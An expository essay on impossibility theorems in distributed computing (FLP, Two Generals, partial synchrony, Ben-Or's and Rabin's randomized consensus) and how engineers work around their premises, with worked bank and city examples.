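# Impossibility results in distributed computing as guides to engineering

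## What an impossibility theorem about distributed systems says

A distributed system is a group of computers, or of programs on one computer, that work on a common task and can influence one another only through messages or shared memory. An impossibility theorem is a mathematical proof that no program can perform a certain task under certain conditions. Theorists have proved such theorems about distributed systems since the mid-1970s, and Lynch (1989), in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, counted more than a hundred when she reviewed the literature for a lecture. Some concern tasks that banks and databases constantly depend on. Engineers have still built systems for those tasks by dropping or weakening one of the proof's conditions. Researchers in AI safety have since proved theorems of similar form about artificial agents that ought to shut down on command, which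 raises the question of whether engineers can treat those theorems in the same way.

### Why several computers must agree

Suppose a bank keeps a customer's balance on three computers in three cities, so that the record survives a fire in any one of them. The program running on each computer is called a process. Let n be the number of processes and f the number that may fail, so here n = 3. The balance is 100, and two requests to withdraw 80 arrive at almost the same moment, one in London and one in Madrid. If the process in each city checks only its own copy, both find enough money and pay, and the bank hands out 160 from an account that held 100. To prevent this, all three processes must agree on which request came first before any of them pays. Databases have the same problem when a transaction involves several machines, because either all of them must record it or none may. *Impossibility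 of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) gives this "transaction commit" problem as a well-known form of the general problem of reaching agreement.

The general problem is consensus. Each process starts with a proposed value and must make a decision it cannot take back. Agreement requires that no two processes decide differently. Validity requires that the decision be a value that some process proposed. Termination requires that every process that has not failed eventually decides. Any two of these conditions are easy to satisfy together, but satisfying all three is difficult. Processes that never decide satisfy agreement and validity, processes that each decide on their own proposal satisfy validity and termination, and processes that always decide on zero satisfy agreement and termination.

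Definitions of validity vary. Lynch recounts that she, Fischer and Paterson weakened theirs after finishing their proof, until it required only that the algorithm be able to reach either of two decisions. Because their theorem rules out even this easier task, it also covers transaction commit, which has different rules for choosing the outcome.

Agreement and validity are safety properties, which require that nothing wrong ever happens. Termination is a liveness property, which requires that something eventually happens. A finite record can prove a breach of safety, as the record of the double payment does, but it cannot prove a breach of termination, because the missing decision might still come later. Lynch encountered this difference in her early work on processes that queue for a shared resource. She needed only a finite run to refute a limit on how often one process may overtake another,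 but to show that a process could wait forever, she had to construct an infinite run in which every process kept taking steps as it should.

### Timing and faults

Whether processes can reach consensus depends on the system model, which is the set of assumptions about timing, faults and communication. In a synchronous system, all processes work in step, and a message sent in one round arrives by the next. If a process in Madrid doesn't receive an expected message from London by then, something has failed. In an asynchronous system, there is no limit on how long a message or a processing step may take, and messages may arrive out of order. A missing message may only be late, so it doesn't prove that anything has failed. A partially synchronous system is between the two. It has time limits, but either they hold only from some unknown moment on, or their size isn't known in advance.

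The mildest process fault that theorists usually consider is a crash, after which the process does nothing more. A process with a Byzantine fault may do anything at all, including telling London that the balance is 100 and Madrid that it is 20. The term covers both software bugs and deliberate attacks. Byzantine faults are much harder to tolerate than crashes. Unless messages carry unforgeable signatures, a group cannot guarantee agreement if a third or more of its members may be Byzantine. The connections between processes can also fail by losing messages.

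Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, express all such assumptions in the same way. They define a system as the set of all its possible runs, where a run is the complete history of one execution. Every run of a synchronous system proceeds in orderly phases, while an asynchronous system also has runs in which a message takes a year to arrive. Dropping an assumption adds runs to the set, and the algorithm must behave correctly in all of them.

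### The form of the theorem

Every impossibility theorem in the field has the form "no algorithm meets this specification in this system model." This means that for every algorithm, the model allows at least one run in which the specification fails. The theorem doesn't establish how often such runs occur, and a system subject to it may work for decades without a failure. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson accordingly write in their abstract of a "possibility" of non-termination.

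An impossibility theorem has both the model and the specification as premises, and changing either can make the theorem inapplicable. For example, suppose each process sends its proposal to all the others, waits until it has all n proposals, and decides on the smallest. This algorithm solves consensus in an asynchronous system where nothing fails. If one process may crash, the FLP theorem (named after Fischer, Lynch and Paterson) applies, and no algorithm can guarantee agreement, validity and termination together. The algorithm above no longer guarantees termination, since a crash can leave the survivors waiting for a proposal that never comes. It still never produces a disagreement, because any two processes that decide have the same n proposals. A designer can therefore avoid the impossibility by changing the model, using hardware that does not crash, or by changing the specification, accepting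 that the system may wait forever.

Consensus is also possible despite crashes if the system is synchronous. Aspnes (2020) points this out in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* and derives a second impossibility from it. A synchronizer is a layer of software that makes an asynchronous network look synchronous to the programs running on it. If a synchronizer could survive crashes, a synchronous agreement algorithm running on it would solve consensus where FLP rules it out. No such synchronizer can exist, so engineers cannot restore synchrony purely in software on a network with no time limits and machines that crash.

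Theorists try to leave as few ways around an impossibility result as they can, so they prove it for the weakest specification and the most powerful system for which the argument still works. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson noticed afterwards that their FLP proof holds even if a process can broadcast to everyone in one indivisible step, so adding that capability does not avoid the result. Some ways around a result always remain, as Aspnes acknowledges in a footnote to one of his impossibility claims: "Without making additional assumptions, always a caveat when discussing impossibility."

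### Indistinguishability

Lynch found that all the proofs she collected rest on one idea, which she calls the limitation of local knowledge. A process can act only on its own state and the messages it has received. If these are the same in two runs, the runs are indistinguishable to the process, and it must act the same way in both, however much they differ elsewhere. (If a process tosses coins, the results count as part of what it has seen.) Attiya and Ellen (2014), in *Indistinguishability*, accordingly treat the state of a process as its knowledge. On their account, proofs of unsolvability show that a process cannot get the knowledge about other processes that the task requires.

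One pair of indistinguishable runs seldom proves much, but the technique becomes powerful when the task is agreement, because then runs can form a chain. Suppose London cannot tell run 1 from run 2. London decides the same in both, and so does everyone else, since they must all agree. If Madrid cannot tell run 2 from run 3, everyone makes that same decision in run 3 too. If a chain of such links joins a run that must end in "yes" to a run that must end in "no", no algorithm can be correct.

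### The Two Generals

The oldest well-known example is the Two Generals problem. Jim Gray described it in 1978 in his notes on database operating systems; Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber had published the same problem under another name in 1975. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if both attack, but a division that attacks alone is destroyed. The generals can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack at dawn. He will not move until he knows the message arrived, so General B sends a reply. But B knows that A will not attack without the reply, so B will not move until he knows it arrived, and so on.

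This back-and-forth makes the result plausible but doesn't prove it, because a proof has to cover every possible scheme. In Aspnes's version, each general starts with a preference to attack or retreat and must decide within a fixed number of rounds. The two decisions must match. If both generals have the same preference and every message arrives, they must follow that preference. In all other cases, any matching pair of decisions is allowed.

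Take any scheme, and consider the run in which both prefer to attack and every message arrives. They must attack. Now remove the last message delivered. Its sender cannot tell the difference, because nothing reaches him afterwards in either run, so he still attacks, and the other general must attack with him. Remove the message before that, and the same reasoning applies. Eventually no message arrives at all and both generals must still attack. From here one can change B's preference to retreat, which A has no means of noticing, and then A's, which B has no means of noticing. Restoring the messages one by one completes the chain. For a scheme with one message from A and one reply from B, it looks like this:

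| Run | A prefers | B prefers | What arrives | Who cannot tell this run from the one above | Both must |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | attack | attack | message and reply | | attack |
| 2 | attack | attack | message only | B | attack |
| 3 | attack | attack | nothing | A | attack |
| 4 | attack | retreat | nothing | A | attack |
| 5 | retreat | retreat | nothing | B | attack |
| 6 | retreat | retreat | message only | A | attack |
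| 7 | retreat | retreat | message and reply | B | attack |

In run 7 both generals prefer to retreat and every message arrives, so the specification requires them to retreat, but the chain requires them to attack. No scheme can do both. The same argument applies to a scheme with k messages, using a chain of 2k + 2 steps instead of six.

This result does not depend on asynchrony. In Aspnes's version, the generals communicate in synchronous rounds, and Lynch remarks that the important factor is uncertain delivery. The theorem complements FLP, in which every message eventually arrives and the difficulty comes from unbounded delay combined with one possible crash.

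In Halpern and Moses's version of the story, every messenger happens to get through. The generals still cannot safely attack, because what a general can safely do depends on the runs he cannot rule out as well as on the one he is in. Halpern and Moses describe the obstacle in terms of knowledge. When A's message arrives, B knows of the plan. When the reply arrives, A knows that B knows. Each delivery adds at most one such level, but a guaranteed joint attack requires every level, a condition they call common knowledge.

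The premises are easy to find, and so are ways around them. If the enemy can catch at most five messengers, A sends six with the same order and both generals attack. If the generals will tolerate a small risk of one attacking alone, they can use a randomized scheme. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) is a recent study of this variant. Letting the two attack at different times does not help, because the proof above assumes only that their decisions must match.

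### Cremers and Hibbard's two values

The premises are easy to find only because somebody has written them down, which nobody had done in the mid-1970s. Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard, at the University of Southern California, were then studying mutual exclusion, the problem of ensuring that two processes never use the same resource at once. Dijkstra and others had published a series of algorithms for it, but according to Lynch, each paper seemed to solve a slightly different problem, and the results were hard to compare.

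Cremers and Hibbard studied two processes that coordinate access to a resource through one shared variable. Either process can read the variable, compute, and write back a new value in a single indivisible step. They asked how many different values the variable must be able to hold. Two are enough ("free" and "taken") if one process may always beat the other to the resource. If each process must eventually get its turn, the best algorithm they could find used three values, and they proved that two were too few.

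The proof is another indistinguishability argument. With only two values available, the variable must hold the same value in many different situations. Cremers and Hibbard went through the cases and showed that some pair of these situations makes the algorithm fail. For example, the first process may be in the same state, and the variable may hold the same value, both when the second process is using the resource and when it is not trying to use it. The first process must eventually go ahead when the second is not trying to use the resource, so it also goes ahead when the second is using it, and both processes use the resource at once.

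For Cremers and Hibbard, stating the theorem was harder than proving it. An algorithm can work even if its designer leaves the rules a little vague, but a claim about all possible algorithms needs a definition of what counts as one. They wanted to require that the system keep making progress, but no system can do so if its processes may stop at any point, so they had to specify when a process must continue. They had to put requests for the resource outside the algorithm's control, because otherwise an algorithm could meet the specification by preventing all requests. They also had to make the system's obligation to grant the resource conditional on users returning it. The title of their 1976 paper, *An Algebraic Approach to Concurrent Programming Control and Related Complexity Problems*, refers to the model but not the theorem.

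In *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025), Lynch recalls that the result excited her because it showed that nontrivial impossibility proofs were feasible in this field, whereas for ordinary sequential programs they were, and remain, very hard to find. She worked with Burns, Fischer and others to extend it from two processes to n. If there is a limit on how often one process may overtake another, the variable needs at least n + 1 values. Under the weaker requirement that no process waits forever, the group expected to prove that about n values were necessary, since with fewer there would not be enough for each process to record its presence. While working out why each attempted proof failed, they found an algorithm that needs only about n/2 values. The algorithm had no practical use, but it showed that the theorem they had been trying to prove was false.

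## The FLP theorem: agreement when a slow computer looks like a dead one

Lynch and her colleagues had found an algorithm for mutual exclusion while trying to prove a theorem, but their search for a consensus algorithm led to an impossibility proof. In her 1989 survey, Lynch recalls that she, Fischer and Paterson first guessed that asynchronous processes could agree despite f crashes if the number of processes, n, was large enough compared with f. They had some reason to think so, because a process that cannot wait for every message can still wait for n − f of them. When they had adapted synchronous agreement algorithms to the asynchronous setting, a few extra processes had sometimes made up for the missing messages. They alternated between algorithms and counterexamples until one counterexample became a proof that no algorithm exists, however large n is and even if f is only 1.

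In her 2025 memoir, Lynch remembers the start a little differently, writing that she did not know how the question would turn out. She says Fischer had been thinking about the same problem because certain distributed databases needed such an algorithm, and that Butler Lampson had apparently suggested it to him during a visit to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The three had their result by late summer 1982.

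### What the theorem states

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson state the theorem as "No consensus protocol is totally correct in spite of one fault." A protocol is the program that the processes follow. To be totally correct, it must satisfy agreement and be able to reach either of two decisions, 0 and 1. In the bank example, 0 could mean that the London withdrawal came first and 1 that the Madrid one did. Some process must also decide in every run in which at most one process crashes and every message to a working process eventually arrives. The theorem covers all deterministic protocols for two or more processes.

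The model assumes favorable conditions for almost everything except timing. In one step, a process checks for a message, receives at most one, computes, and sends any finite number of messages. The network never loses, corrupts or duplicates a message. A process may check for a message and find none even though one is on its way, but if it keeps checking, it eventually receives every message sent to it. The processes have no clocks, so they cannot use timeouts, and nothing notifies them of a crash, so they cannot tell a dead process from a slow one.

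### Bivalent and univalent configurations

The proof tracks which decisions are still reachable from each configuration, a snapshot of the whole system consisting of the state of every process and all the messages in transit. A configuration is bivalent if both decisions are still reachable from it, and univalent if only one is (0-valent or 1-valent, depending on which). A bivalent configuration can become univalent, but a univalent one always keeps its valence. A configuration can be univalent long before any process has decided, or has enough information to decide. Harvard's *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility*, a set of lecture notes, uses solid red and solid blue for the two univalent cases and stripes for the bivalent one.

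Every protocol that tolerates a crash has at least one bivalent start. Suppose the third process in the bank example is in Rome, and write the proposals in the order London, Madrid, Rome. The starts 000, 001, 011 and 111 form a chain in which each differs from the next in one proposal. If everyone proposes 0, the decision must be 0, and if everyone proposes 1, it must be 1. Suppose every start is univalent. Then somewhere along the chain a 0-valent start is next to a 1-valent one, say 001 next to 011, which differ only in Madrid's proposal. If Madrid crashes before taking a step, London and Rome can run identically from either start and must reach the same decision. One of the two starts therefore allows both decisions, which contradicts the assumption that it is univalent. The same argument works for any number of processes.

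The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* points out that, as a consequence, the decision in any crash-tolerant protocol must, for some sets of proposals, depend not only on the proposals but also on delays and failures.

### The decider

A system that starts bivalent and reaches a decision must at some point go from a bivalent configuration to a univalent one in a single step. Lynch's favorite version of the proof, by Bridgeland and Watro, examines which process takes that step.

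In one protocol that works as long as nothing fails, London and Madrid send their proposals to Rome, which adopts whichever arrives first and announces it. While London's 0 and Madrid's 1 are both on their way, the configuration is bivalent, and Rome can bring about either decision by its own steps alone. Bridgeland and Watro call such a process a decider. They showed that every protocol that works without failures and can start in a bivalent configuration can reach a configuration with a decider.

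Without failures the protocol always reaches a decision, so no run in which all messages arrive can stay bivalent forever. If every message could always arrive while leaving the outcome open, the network could deliver them all that way, one after another, and nobody would ever decide. Some bivalent configuration must therefore have a message m that settles the outcome whenever it arrives, however long the network delays it. Both decisions are still reachable from that configuration, and m can arrive on the way to either, so m settles the outcome as 0 with some delays and as 1 with others. If we compare these cases step by step, we find a single step such that delivering m just before it leads to 0 and delivering m just after it leads to 1.

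Suppose m is addressed to Rome. If the extra step were Madrid's, the order would make no difference, because a step in Rome and a step in Madrid have the same combined effect whichever comes first. The resulting configuration would have to be both 0-valent and 1-valent. So the extra step is also Rome's, and the decision depends on which of two messages reaches Rome first. (In some protocols, one of the two is an empty step, in which Rome looks for a message and finds none.)

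Suppose Rome goes silent at this point. It may have crashed, so London and Madrid must be able to decide without it. If they decide on 0, Rome may already have taken the steps that lead to 1, with its messages still on their way, and London and Madrid would have seen the same thing. If they decide on 1, Rome may likewise have taken the steps that lead to 0. Waiting doesn't help, because they can never tell from Rome's silence that it has crashed. A protocol with a decider therefore cannot tolerate a crash, and a crash-tolerant protocol without a decider is not guaranteed to terminate even when nothing fails.

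Lynch prefers this arrangement because it yields not only a contradiction but also some positive information about protocols that work without failures. That information had practical meaning in 1982. Fischer and colleagues observed that the asynchronous commit protocols then in use all seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", an interval in which one slow or unreachable process could hold up all the others indefinitely. Practitioners widely believed such windows were unavoidable, and the theorem confirmed it.

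### A run that never ends

The original proof takes the same facts in the opposite order. It assumes a crash-tolerant protocol, which cannot have a decider, so from any bivalent configuration the network can always deliver any given message in a way that leaves the outcome open. Fischer and colleagues use this to build an endless run. They put the processes in a queue, and the network delivers the oldest message addressed to the first one, after some other messages if necessary, so that the configuration is still bivalent. That process then moves to the back of the queue, and they repeat the step with the next one. In the resulting run, every process takes infinitely many steps and every message arrives, but no process ever decides.

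No process crashes in this run. The processes still fail to agree because the designer, knowing that any process could crash, cannot rely on a single one to decide.

A protocol for the three cities shows what such a run looks like. In each round, every process sends its preferred value to the other two and waits until it has heard from one of them. If the value it receives matches its own, it sends that value to the others as a proposal. Otherwise it sends them a blank. It then waits again to hear from one of them. A process that now holds two proposals, its own and the one it received, decides on their value and keeps taking part so that the others can finish. A process that holds one proposal and one blank adopts the proposed value as its preference, and a process that holds two blanks switches its preference to 1. In outline, this is the algorithm Michael Ben-Or published in 1983, as described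 in Brooker's *Distributed Consensus* (2014), except that Ben-Or's processes toss a coin when they hold two blanks.

This protocol never produces a disagreement. A proposal needs two matching preferences out of three, so two processes cannot propose different values in the same round. If one process decides on a value, at least two of the three have proposed that value, so each of the others receives at least one of those proposals and adopts the value.

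The protocol also survives any single crash. The remaining two processes eventually hear only from each other and decide within two rounds. But suppose all three are working, London and Madrid prefer 0, Rome prefers 1, and messages arrive in the following order:

| Process | Prefers | Hears first from | Sends | Then hears first from | Now prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0 | Madrid (0) | proposal of 0 | Madrid (blank) | 0 |
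| Madrid | 0 | Rome (1) | blank | London (proposal of 0) | 0 |
| Rome | 1 | London (0) | blank | Madrid (blank) | 1 |

The remaining messages arrive too late to affect the round. The preferences haven't changed, so if the delays keep repeating, every later round ends the same way. The configuration is bivalent every time. If London and Madrid had heard from each other first, both would have proposed 0 and the decision would have been 0. If both had heard from Rome first, nobody would have proposed anything and all three would have switched to 1.

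A protocol that waits for Rome can get stuck because a slow computer looks like a dead one. That doesn't explain the run in the table, because no process in this protocol waits for a particular other process, so none needs to know whether another is slow or dead. The proof was needed to show that avoiding such waits doesn't solve the problem either.

### What the theorem leaves open

Fischer and colleagues also proved that consensus is possible if crashes happen only at the beginning. Suppose some processes are dead from the start, nobody knows which, a strict majority is alive, and no more die. Each live process announces itself and waits until it and the processes it has heard from form a majority. It then reports its proposal and whom it heard from, and waits for the same report from every process it has learned of, directly or through others. From these reports, all the live processes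 can work out the same core group and apply a fixed rule to its proposals. The protocol fails if a process announces itself and then dies before sending its report, because the others wait for it forever. The impossibility theorem therefore depends on the possibility that a process could crash during the protocol.

It also leaves agreement untouched. The three-city protocol loses only the guarantee of a decision, and only in some runs.

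Such runs are rare if delays are random. Suppose each process is equally likely to hear first from either of the other two. To stay in the pattern of two processes preferring 0 and one preferring 1, exactly one of the two that prefer 0 must hear first from the other, which has probability 1/2. Then exactly one of the two processes that sent blanks must hear the proposal first, which also has probability 1/2. The pattern therefore survives one round with probability 1/4, and ten rounds with probability less than one in a million. Once it breaks, a decision follows within two rounds.

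*Byzantine Consensus in the Random Asynchronous Model* (Danezis, Komatovic and colleagues, 2025) proves general results of this kind. In its model, message delays are unbounded, but a random draw determines which process next receives a message, and from whom. Deterministic protocols can then guarantee agreement in every run and termination with probability 1 when up to f of the n processes may crash, as long as n is at least 2f + 1. This is consistent with FLP because the endless schedules still exist, though together they have probability zero. Danezis and colleagues wanted to explain why asynchronous protocols they had observed on ordinary wide-area networks kept making decisions over long periods, even with the random coin left out to save computing time.

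Aspnes, in *Fast Deterministic Consensus in a Noisy Environment*, found something similar for processes that share memory. In his model, an adversary chooses the delays, but random noise disturbs them. His protocol relies on one process getting far enough ahead that the others adopt its preference, and does nothing else to bring them to agreement. The expected work per process grows only with the logarithm of the number of processes.

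Both results depend on nobody controlling the timing completely. In an early version of their model, Danezis and colleagues drew individual messages at random, and found that Byzantine processes could regain control of the order by flooding the network with messages. *Effectively Nonblocking Consensus Procedures Can Execute Forever* (Constable, 2011) turns the FLP proof into a method for constructing endless runs. Given a protocol and a proof that it can still reach a decision from every reachable state, the method computes a schedule under which it never does. In principle, someone could use this to build what Constable calls an "undefeatable attacker". A designer who dismisses endless runs as too unlikely is assuming something about the network and about who can interfere with it.

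### Consensus in practice

Many readers have nevertheless taken the theorem to mean that computers cannot reach consensus at all. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, called this reading "extremely common" in 2014, and it has persisted. *Circumventing the FLP Impossibility Result with Open Atomic Ethernet* (2026) complains that people routinely cite the theorem as proof that distributed consensus is impossible. *The Computer System Trail* (2026), for example, argues that because real machines crash and real networks are asynchronous, the theorem implies that "no consensus algorithm really exists!"

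The premises are roughly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The theorem rules out a deterministic algorithm that also guarantees a decision in every run of the asynchronous model. A comparison later in the same text has the correct version, that nobody can guarantee termination. Real networks are also not asynchronous in the theorem's full sense. Their delays vary and sometimes have no guaranteed limit, but the endless run requires the right delay at every step, forever, given what every process is doing. Real computers also have resources that the model excludes. Harvard's *Failure detectors*, a later lecture in the same course, raises the students' likely objection ("how does Google even work??") and answers that real servers have clocks and sources of randomness, which servers in the FLP model lack.

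Brooker's own paraphrase is that "exactly this problem is impossible in exactly this system model". The 1985 paper has a similar warning in its conclusion, that the results do not show that such problems cannot be "solved" in practice. Fischer and colleagues call there for models with more realistic timing assumptions and for less stringent requirements, such as termination with probability 1, and they could already cite progress on both. The technical report that Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1982) issued under the same title contains the theorem and the proof but not this conclusion. Like the later paper, it says that the problem has no robust solution "without further assumptions", but it does not explain what those assumptions might be.

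### How designers reacted

Some leading researchers could not quite believe the result and went through the proof several times, according to Lynch's memoir. People who built databases were designing protocols for transaction commit and arguing informally that these were correct, but the theorem seemed to imply otherwise.

In 1989, Lynch described how several system designers had reacted to the theorem. One said "of course", because her experience with commit protocols had already led her to believe that nothing of the kind could work. Lynch adds that this designer probably could not have said exactly what was impossible, or under which assumptions. Others had begun to cite the theorem when they presented their systems, explaining that a certain behaviour was impossible and then describing the weaker guarantee they offered instead. One group learned that a property they believed their system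 had was impossible. They kept the project and used the result to clarify what they claimed for it.

These are one theorist's recollections of people she does not name, and she had a stake in the theorem. Jennifer Welch and Nir Shavit, also theorists, wrote the citation when the paper won the Dijkstra Prize, an award for influential work in distributed computing. They likewise credit the paper with prompting designers to state the circumstances under which their systems work. Brooker, who builds such systems for a living, was less satisfied. Nearly 25 years after Lynch expressed the hope that impossibility results would make developers clarify their claims, he called it "something of a hopeful dream".

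## Partial synchrony, randomness and failure detectors: three ways to make agreement possible

Theorists were already finding ways around the FLP result when the paper appeared in 1985. An earlier version, a 1982 technical report, had prompted two randomized algorithms in 1983, and a model with limited timing guarantees followed in 1984. A third approach, from 1991, gives processes unreliable hints about which others have crashed.

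### Partial synchrony

The FLP model sets no limit on how long a message may take or how much faster one process may run than another. In *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus*, Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer extended the FLP proof to systems with only one of these limits. In such systems, a single crash still makes consensus impossible if nothing else restricts the order of events. A designer therefore needs both limits, but few real networks can guarantee either one permanently.

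Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), showed that either of two weaker timing assumptions is enough for consensus. Let Δ be the longest time a message can take. Under the first assumption, Δ exists but nobody knows its value. The designer can't just guess a value and treat slower processes as crashed, because if the guess is too low, every process soon counts as faulty, and the definition of consensus allows faulty processes to disagree. Under the second, the designer knows Δ, but it holds only after an unknown moment called the global stabilization time. Before then, messages may arrive late or not at all.

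Dwork and colleagues explain the difference as a game between the designer and an adversary who controls the delays. In a synchronous system, the adversary chooses the delay bound Δ, and the designer then writes a protocol for it. If the bound is unknown, the designer writes the protocol before the adversary chooses Δ. If the stabilization time is unknown, the adversary chooses Δ, the designer writes the protocol, and the adversary then chooses when Δ begins to hold.

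Any protocol that solves consensus with an unknown stabilization time is safe even if the delays never settle. Suppose such a protocol produced two conflicting decisions by noon in an asynchronous run. The delays could still settle at one o'clock, so there is another run, identical until noon, in which they do. That run satisfies the timing assumption but contains a disagreement, so the protocol did not solve consensus after all. The same argument doesn't work for termination, because no finite part of a run can violate it.

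The protocol that Dwork and colleagues give for crash faults works in phases of four rounds, and the processes take turns leading a phase:

1. Every process tells the leader which of the proposed values it can accept.
2. If at least n − f processes accept some value, the leader asks everyone to lock it.
3. Each process that receives the request locks the value, records the phase number and sends an acknowledgement. The leader decides on the value if it receives f + 1 acknowledgements.
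4. The processes tell one another about their locks. A process that learns of a later lock on a different value releases its own.

A process that has locked a value accepts no other. Suppose a system has three processes, London, Madrid and Rome, one of which may crash, and London leads the first phase. London and Madrid lock 0, London decides on 0, and London crashes before its decision reaches Rome. To propose 1 later, Rome would need two processes that accept 1, but London has crashed and Madrid accepts only 0, so only 0 can still be decided. If London's request had reached no other process, London would have locked 0 but lacked the acknowledgements to decide, and Madrid and Rome could then have agreed on 1.

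Once messages arrive on time, one exchange of locks leaves at most one locked value among the working processes, and the next working leader can complete the decision. Every working process decides within 4(n + 1) rounds after stabilization (16 rounds for three processes), so delays only have to stay within the limit for that long.

If the processes know Δ, they make each round long enough for messages to arrive. If they don't, they make each round one step longer than the last. Eventually the rounds are longer than Δ, and the protocol then runs as if the delays had just settled.

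The table gives the number of processes that deterministic protocols need to tolerate f faults, according to Dwork and colleagues. In an omission fault, a process follows its program but loses some of the messages it sends or receives.

| Type of fault | Synchronous | Partially synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | any number may fail | 2f + 1 | impossible |
| Omission | any number may fail | 2f + 1 | impossible |
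| Byzantine, with unforgeable signatures | any number may fail | 3f + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | impossible |

Agreement under partial synchrony thus requires a majority of working processes, even if the only faults are crashes. Suppose there are four processes, two of which may crash. London and Madrid propose 0, Rome and Vienna propose 1, and messages between the two pairs are very slow. London and Madrid must be able to decide alone, since the others may have crashed, and as far as they can tell everyone proposed 0, so they decide on 0. By the same reasoning, Rome and Vienna decide on 1. Even if the delays settle immediately afterwards, the two pairs have already made different decisions.

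For Byzantine faults, the proof adds a third group that behaves towards one side as if it supported 0 and towards the other as if it supported 1. Signatures don't prevent this, because the group only needs to sign its own messages. In a synchronous system the two honest sides could compare those messages before deciding, but here the messages between them may arrive too late.

Another, smaller drawback is that if messages can be lost before stabilization, every crash-tolerant protocol has some run in which at least one working process must keep sending messages forever. Dwork and colleagues note that in practice it is enough to repeat the decision until everyone has received it.

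### Ben-Or's coins

Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, kept the unlimited delays of the FLP model but let the processes toss coins. The three-city protocol in the previous section is a version of his algorithm without the coins, and an unlucky pattern of delays could keep it running forever. The coin tosses break such patterns because the network cannot influence their outcomes.

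His algorithm tolerates f crashes if f is less than n/2. Each process repeats these steps:

1. It sends its preference, 0 or 1, to everyone and waits for n − f preferences, including its own.
2. If more than n/2 of all the processes have sent it the same value, it sends everyone a proposal of that value. Otherwise it sends a blank. It then waits for n − f of these second messages.
3. If it has more than f proposals, it decides on their value. If it has at least one, it adopts that value as its preference. If it has only blanks, it tosses a fair coin to choose its next preference.

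When n = 2f + 1, the rules become simpler, as in the version given in Decentralized Thoughts' *Asynchronous Agreement Part Two* (2022). A process waits for f + 1 messages each time. It makes a proposal only if all the preferences match, and it decides only if all the second messages are proposals. With five processes and f = 2, a first round might go as follows:

| Process | Prefers | Preferences received | Sends | Second messages received | Next preference |
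|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | proposal of 0 | one proposal, two blanks | 0 (adopted) |
| Madrid | 0 | 0, 1, 1 | blank | one proposal, two blanks | 0 (adopted) |
| Paris | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | blank | three blanks | 1 (coin) |
| Rome | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | blank | three blanks | 0 (coin) |
| Vienna | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | blank | three blanks | 0 (coin) |

Four processes now prefer 0. In round 2, suppose London, Madrid and Rome each receive three 0s and propose 0, while Paris and Vienna receive the 1 from Paris and send blanks. London receives all three proposals and decides on 0. The others may receive fewer, but each process waits for three messages and only two processes sent blanks, so each receives at least one proposal. They all adopt 0, and in round 3 every process that is still working decides on 0.

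If the messages had arrived in a less helpful order, with everyone receiving the 1 from Paris in round 2, all five would have sent blanks and tossed coins. But if Paris had tossed a 0 in round 1, everyone would have preferred 0, and no order of delivery could have prevented a decision in round 2.

Ben-Or claimed that this works even against an adversary who controls all the delays and sees everything that has happened so far, including past coin tosses. This is harder to prove than it looks, because the adversary can see one process's toss before determining what the slower processes will do. Aguilera and Toueg (2012), in *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm*, say that earlier published proofs had assumed either fewer crashes or a less well-informed adversary. Their proof groups the rounds into pairs. Whatever the adversary does, some outcome of the tosses in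 each pair leaves all the processes with the same preference. A pair involves at most 2n tosses, so this outcome has a probability of at least 1/2²ⁿ, which is 1/1024 for five processes. The probability that it fails to occur in k pairs in a row is then at most (1 − 1/1024)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows.

The algorithm therefore terminates with probability 1. As with random delays, endless runs remain possible but have a total probability of zero. Aspnes explains in *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* why the algorithm cannot eliminate them. If it terminated for every sequence of tosses, a programmer could replace the coins with a fixed list of outcomes and obtain the deterministic protocol that FLP rules out. Agreement, however, must hold in every run, because a disagreement would happen after a finite number of tosses and so have a probability above zero.

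The main drawback is that, in the worst case, the processes have to wait until nearly all their coins happen to match. Five coins match with probability 1/16, but a hundred match with probability less than one in 10²⁹. Ben-Or acknowledged that the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially with n, but showed that it stays constant if f grows no faster than the square root of n. In a hundred coin flips, the number of heads typically differs from fifty by about five, and an adversary who can hold back only a few votes cannot hide that imbalance.

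Small systems can do much better than the worst case suggests. Brooker simulated 100,000 runs with five processes and one possible fault, and found that they took surprisingly few rounds.

### Rabin's shared coin

Rabin's *Randomized Byzantine Generals* (1983) avoids the wait for matching coins by giving all the processes the same coin. Before the system starts, a trusted dealer chooses a long list of random bits and uses Adi Shamir's secret-sharing method to divide each bit into shares for the processes. Any f + 1 shares reveal the bit, but f shares reveal nothing about it, so the f faulty processes cannot learn it by themselves.

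In each round, a process collects values from n − f processes, finds the most common one and counts how often it occurs. The processes exchange their shares and learn the round's bit only after counting. A process keeps the most common value if its count is at least n/2 when the bit is 0, or at least n − 2f when the bit is 1. Otherwise it records that the system is faulty, which is also permitted if the working processes started with different values.

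A single fixed threshold would not be enough, because Byzantine processes could send different values to different processes, pushing some counts above the threshold and others below it. But they cannot do this at both thresholds in the same round, because the thresholds are too far apart. With 21 processes, two of them faulty, the thresholds are 10.5 and 17. The faulty processes also have to send their values before they know which threshold will apply, so in each round there is at least a one-half chance that all the working processes make the same choice.

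Rabin's algorithm needs an expected four rounds, however large n and f are. It requires signatures, a trusted dealer and enough random bits to be provided in advance, and in an asynchronous system fewer than a tenth of the processes may be faulty. The processes can't easily replace the dealer by generating a shared coin when they need it. *Flipping Coins in Many Pockets* (1984) proves that agreeing on a fair coin takes at least as many phases as Byzantine agreement itself.

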